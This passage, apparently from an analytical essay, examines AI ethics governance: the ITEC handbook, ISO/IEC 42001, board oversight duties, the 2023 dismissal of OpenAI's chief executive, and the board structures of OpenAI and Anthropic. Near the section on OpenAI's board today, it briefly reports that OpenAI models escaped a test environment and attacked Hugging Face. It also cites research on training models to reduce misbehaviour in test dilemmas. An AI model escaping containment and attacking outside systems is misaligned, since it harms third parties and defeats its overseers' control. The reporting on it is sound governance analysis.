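The company does have some internal checks. Its quality department, which tests products against their specifications, could hold back a product that fails an ethical requirement. The board approves the project in stage 1, the governance framework in stage 3 and the yearly assessments in stage 5. But if the chief executive and the board agree to skip a stage, the roadmap gives nobody the power to stop them. Uncommitted leaders are one of the authors' five reasons for failure, and the roadmap only works for a company whose leaders are already committed.

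The yearly checklist for stage 5 is also a poor guide to whether the system works. Four of its ten items concern the company's image: whether it has carried out its public relations plan, employees are satisfied with its stand, journals have published its practices, and competitors and analysts recognise its efforts. No item directly covers whether the company's products harmed anyone, although the chief executive is supposed to review their social and environmental effects once a year.

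The authors wanted companies to have procedures that others could audit, and they expected outside certifiers to appear. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, came out in December 2023, six months after the handbook. It covers much of the same ground, including leadership, responsibilities, risk assessment, training and internal review, but it sets requirements, whereas the handbook gives advice. A company can hire an independent certification body to check whether it meets them. The auditors return regularly and can withdraw the certificate, which may matter to customers, while a company that abandons the ITEC roadmap halfway has no certificate to lose. But the standard is also voluntary, and it applies to how a company manages AI, so a certified company can still release a harmful product.

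The largest developers will soon have a different kind of auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply. These commitments are also voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. President Donald Trump has shown little interest in forcing anyone to stop. Condon quotes him telling reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

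The handbook and the ISO standard could work well together for an ordinary company. The handbook is more helpful on how to begin and whom to put in charge, and an outside auditor can check whether the company has done what it planned.

### Who uses the handbook

Most public support for the handbook has come as endorsements. Steve Milligan, a former chief executive of the data storage company Western Digital, wrote in the foreword that he "started as a skeptic" and now wished he'd had the book when he ran the company. The authors thank him for helping with the project, so he is not an independent judge. The technology publication TechTarget listed the handbook among 12 top resources for building an ethical AI framework, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *12 top Resources to Build an Ethical AI Framework*. On its page, the center compares the handbook's approach to DevSecOps,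 the practice of building security checks into software development from the start.

Neither endorsement describes a company that has worked through the roadmap. The handbook mentions two companies that used earlier Markkula Center tools. Seagate, which makes data storage devices, assessed its ethical culture with the center's method, now one of the resources for stage 2. Google drew on the center's 2018 training materials when developing its approach to AI ethics. Both companies used these tools before the handbook was published, so this shows that they found parts of it useful, but not that the whole system works.

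ITEC's web page for *The ITEC Handbook*, by Flahaux, Green and Skeet, lists no company that has adopted it. Some may have done so without announcing it, because anyone can download the book for free. In his introductory note, Tighe called the handbook a work in progress that would grow with feedback from the organisations that applied it, but no new edition has followed.

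## What boards of directors owe: AI oversight and the OpenAI crisis

The ITEC roadmap depends on the board's support. Skeet has written and spoken about directors mostly without her handbook co-authors. Her advice ranges from a practical question about data to a broad claim that boards are accountable for their company's culture.

Directors of companies buying AI can ask where a system's training data came from without getting lost in technical detail, Skeet told Corporate Board Member. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *What to ask About AI* quotes her as saying they can also advise managers to choose a system with "an identifiable training data set". A company that knows the sources can check for personal information, copyrighted work or groups of people missing from the data. But developers of large general-purpose models publish little about their data, so a director may get no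 useful answer. Directors should also ask how the system performed on the company's own cases, because a well-documented data set can still produce a bad system.

In an essay for Fortune in January 2024, Skeet recalled a director telling her five years earlier that he would be laughed out of the boardroom for putting ethics on the agenda, but ChatGPT had changed that. She argued that AI makes people uneasy because a person who does something awful usually faces consequences and a machine doesn't, so the public looks for a human to blame. Executives and directors should therefore create the conditions that make people more likely to use ethics in decisions. She wrote that researchers have identified these conditions but didn't list them. She probably meant something close to the levers in *Ethics by Design*.

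Skeet's main example was Cruise, the self-driving car company, which stopped all driverless operations in 2023 after a series of traffic incidents and soon lost its chief executive. She took this as a sign that a very strict safety standard was emerging. She left out that one of Cruise's cars had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and that California's regulator suspended the company's permits partly because, it said, Cruise had not been open about what happened. Directors could learn at least as much from that lack of openness as from the number of accidents.

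### Ethical culture and the law

Skeet holds that boards have long been accountable for a company's ethical culture. She discussed this with two company directors, Sue Siegel and James White, in the Markkula Center's webinar on 23 April 2026. According to Skeet's *Webinar Replay*, Siegel advised boards to examine incentives and look for patterns in internal audits and in quiet departures from particular groups of staff, since managers' reports are only one source of information. White told directors to visit the factories or restaurants they oversee.

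Skeet supports her claim with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the New York Stock Exchange's rules for listed companies and the Federal Sentencing Guidelines. Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, requires public companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers. The exchange requires a code of conduct for directors, officers and employees. The sentencing guidelines support her claim most directly, because they call for a culture that encourages ethical conduct and for board oversight of the company's ethics programme. But they mainly affect how courts punish a company after a conviction, and they don't let anyone sue a director over a bad culture.

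The legal duty of oversight is much narrower. It comes from the 1996 *Caremark* decision in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore it. A breach requires bad faith, not just poor judgment.

Few of these lawsuits succeed, but the duty has force. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, the most important risk an ice cream maker faces. A similar claim over Boeing's 737 MAX settled for $237.5 million.

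Suppose a company sells AI software that reads medical scans. If its directors receive regular reports of missed tumours and act on them, they have probably met the legal duty, even if they never ask whether engineers are afraid to report mistakes. Skeet would want them to ask, and she has a good practical reason. Frightened engineers will leave things out of the reports the directors rely on.

### Can AI reason about right and wrong?

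Skeet does not think companies can hand moral judgment to software. At a conference in December 2024, she said that AI "doesn't have the capacity for moral reasoning". Fortune's *Morals and human-level judgement are among the things that AI tech cannot* (2024) reports her explanation that people develop this ability gradually, as they learn to read and write. She said they reach "full form consciousness" at about 40, and that some never do.

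This describes how people come to reason morally, but it doesn't follow that a machine couldn't learn to do so differently. People also learn to read gradually, yet AI systems handle text very well without developing as children do.

Research from 2026 weakens the simplest form of her claim but doesn't refute it. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), trained older versions of the company's Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training was quite unlike the test. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the score but not the results of separate audits. So some ethical training carries over to new situations, but a test of behaviour can't show whether a model that behaves better also understands why an act is wrong. In December 2026, Anthropic's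 interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, warned that such training "often generalizes poorly".

Skeet's advice to directors applies whether or not a model can reason well. Nobody can punish a model or sue it for damages, so people would still have to answer for its decisions.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled a profit-seeking business, so Microsoft had no say despite having invested $13 billion. According to *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023), the company told employees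 that the cause was a "breakdown in communications" unrelated to safety or finance. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to stay on the board.

### Skeet's argument for the board

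Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, published her view on 27 November. The core of her argument is short:

1. A nonprofit board has a special duty to ensure that the organisation meets its mission.
2. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity.
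3. A board that believes its chief executive is not fulfilling the mission has cause to act.

It follows that OpenAI's board could remove Altman if it believed he was failing humanity in this sense. Skeet acknowledged that nobody outside yet knew how he had misled the board, so she couldn't judge whether the directors were right about him, and she didn't try to in the essay. The headline, however, states that they were right and that "in the battle between AI profits and ethics, it's no contest", whereas the essay ends by suggesting that OpenAI's employees "may be more profit-oriented" than its board. The Markkula Center kept "they Made the Right Choice" in the title when it published the essay on its own site.

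A nonprofit's directors must look after its mission. Boards can usually dismiss a chief executive without proving any failing, so OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss theirs, but it is less clear whether they used that power well.

The mission gave the board little guidance, because directors can't easily tell when a chief executive is failing "all of humanity". Skeet noticed that it reads more like a vision statement, but she treated this as a side issue when it matters more than that. She thought the mission might call for caution. OpenAI's charter partly supports her, since it promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and help it instead. But the charter also says that OpenAI must be at the leading edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, so Altman could have quoted it in favour of speed.

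Skeet also wondered whether OpenAI was close to AGI and the board feared the result. Neither of the two main accounts that followed supports this guess.

### What came out later

OpenAI gave its account in March 2024, in a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused his dismissal. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. Two members of the new board oversaw the review, and OpenAI published only the summary.

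Toner told her side on a podcast that May. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about safety procedures. The directors had kept their plan secret because they expected him to undermine it. Toner was defending her own decision, but others made similar allegations. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI executives had collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty, many with screenshots. In one, he falsely said that the legal department had approved skipping a safety test.

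These accounts suggest a stronger argument than Skeet could have made in 2023. Directors can't judge whether a company is serving its mission if its chief executive misleads them. Repeated dishonesty would therefore be a good reason to dismiss him even if every product was safe. If Toner's account is broadly right, the board had cause to act, as Skeet argues in her essay. The headline's claim that the board made the right choice needs more support, because a justified dismissal can still be a mistake if the directors handle it badly enough.

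Skeet wrote that OpenAI, which describes itself as a research and deployment company, could be neither "if most of the staff quits" or the money runs out. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have continued much the same work under a board with no duty to humanity. MacLellan quotes Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara, who thought the directors might have made the right call and still put the mission at risk.

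The directors had said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That is right in principle, since a nonprofit shouldn't continue work it believes is harmful. But according to WilmerHale, they hadn't expected to destabilise the company. They hadn't convinced the staff or found a successor the staff would accept, and they gave the public almost no reasons.

If employees can always overrule the board by threatening to quit, though, the board has very little control. OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because he was arranging a deal that would let them sell some of their shares, so Skeet's suggestion that they cared more about profit than the board did is plausible. They may also have liked him, or resented losing their chief executive without an explanation.

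### Divided loyalties

Skeet also criticised the directors. Toner had co-written a paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI's approach to safety and praise a competitor, Anthropic. Skeet thought that this violated the duty of loyalty and that Toner should have resigned if she felt strongly about writing it.

That is too harsh. The duty of loyalty mainly forbids directors from putting their own or someone else's interests ahead of the organisation's, and Toner had no known financial interest in Anthropic. OpenAI was a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, and an honest comparison of safety practices could serve that mission. But she did have a conflict, because Georgetown University employed her to do such research, and public criticism by a director could hurt OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating it. She should have told the other directors before publication and let them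 decide how to handle it.

Skeet held Altman to a similar standard. He was trying to start two other companies, and she saw "some evidence" that OpenAI was not his absolute priority. She also said the startup investor Y Combinator had asked him to leave because of his outside interests. Its co-founder Paul Graham later disputed this, saying he and his partner had told Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI and would have been happy to keep him.

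Later events have supported Skeet's main point. Altman holds more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page from October 2026. Skeet worried mostly about his attention, but these investments raise a more serious problem, because a contract that is bad for OpenAI could be good for him.

She was kindest to Microsoft, which she called "the most clear-eyed" about protecting its own interests. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman a job and also supported his return, so he came out well either way. This account of Microsoft's tactics is convincing, but Skeet doesn't consider whether the company acted for the common good, as the ITEC handbook she had published five months earlier says companies should. Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat believable and left very little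 power to a board that was meant to keep profit out of the decision.

### OpenAI's board today

The structure that Skeet defended no longer exists. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) explains that Altman originally planned to make the business independent of the nonprofit board. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan and reached a compromise with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against investors' interests. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, "remains in control".

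The Foundation has about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* is therefore mistaken to infer from the stake that the nonprofit board gave up nearly three-quarters of its control.

The more important change is that those directors no longer have to put profit second in decisions outside safety and security, as Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, noted when the deal was done. In decisions about safety and security they may consider only the mission, according to the coalition (Not For Private Gain, 2026). If the events of 2023 happened again, today's directors might have to weigh investors' interests before dismissing Altman, because by OpenAI's own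 account safety was not the reason for his dismissal.

The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays twice and met no resistance. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required".

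It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff. These are the facts that matter most under the legal duty of oversight, which depends on whether serious warnings reach the directors.

Limited independence is another weakness. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. Kolter was the only Foundation director not on the company's board until September 2026, when AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director.

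### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides power differently. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of its directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A single share owned jointly by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company first filed these plans in October 2026 and completed its share offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

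Public shareholders therefore have almost no control. The founders' special vote ends once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Skeet's argument about OpenAI doesn't fully apply to Anthropic, because it starts from a nonprofit board's special duty to its mission. Anthropic's directors must balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company's conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. On paper, the directors the trust elects could still outvote the founders and dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

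In practice, the trust's directors may not always have a majority. On 7 October one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left its directors with three votes out of six, and the chief executive could break a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), described these rules before the company changed its structure for the offering. The trust's power also exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on Anthropic's nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

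Before the filing, Skeet described the trust in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Meet Daniela Amodei, President of Anthropic*. She says the company can consider interests other than profit and intends the trust to keep its governance in line with its mission. She doesn't judge whether the design works or discuss the founders' special vote.

Lévesque (2026) is more sceptical. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, she compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three, despite their different structures, end up favouring financial interests when these conflict with the mission. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence against a conclusion that sweeping. The company refused to let the government use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared it a supply chain risk. Skeet, quoted in the Markkula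 Center for Applied Ethics' *SF High-Tech AI Firm Declared a Supply Chain Risk to National Security*, took Anthropic to be asking "can we just slow down". But that dispute was between the company and the government, so it is little evidence of what the trust's directors would do if they disagreed with the founders and the staff took the founders' side.
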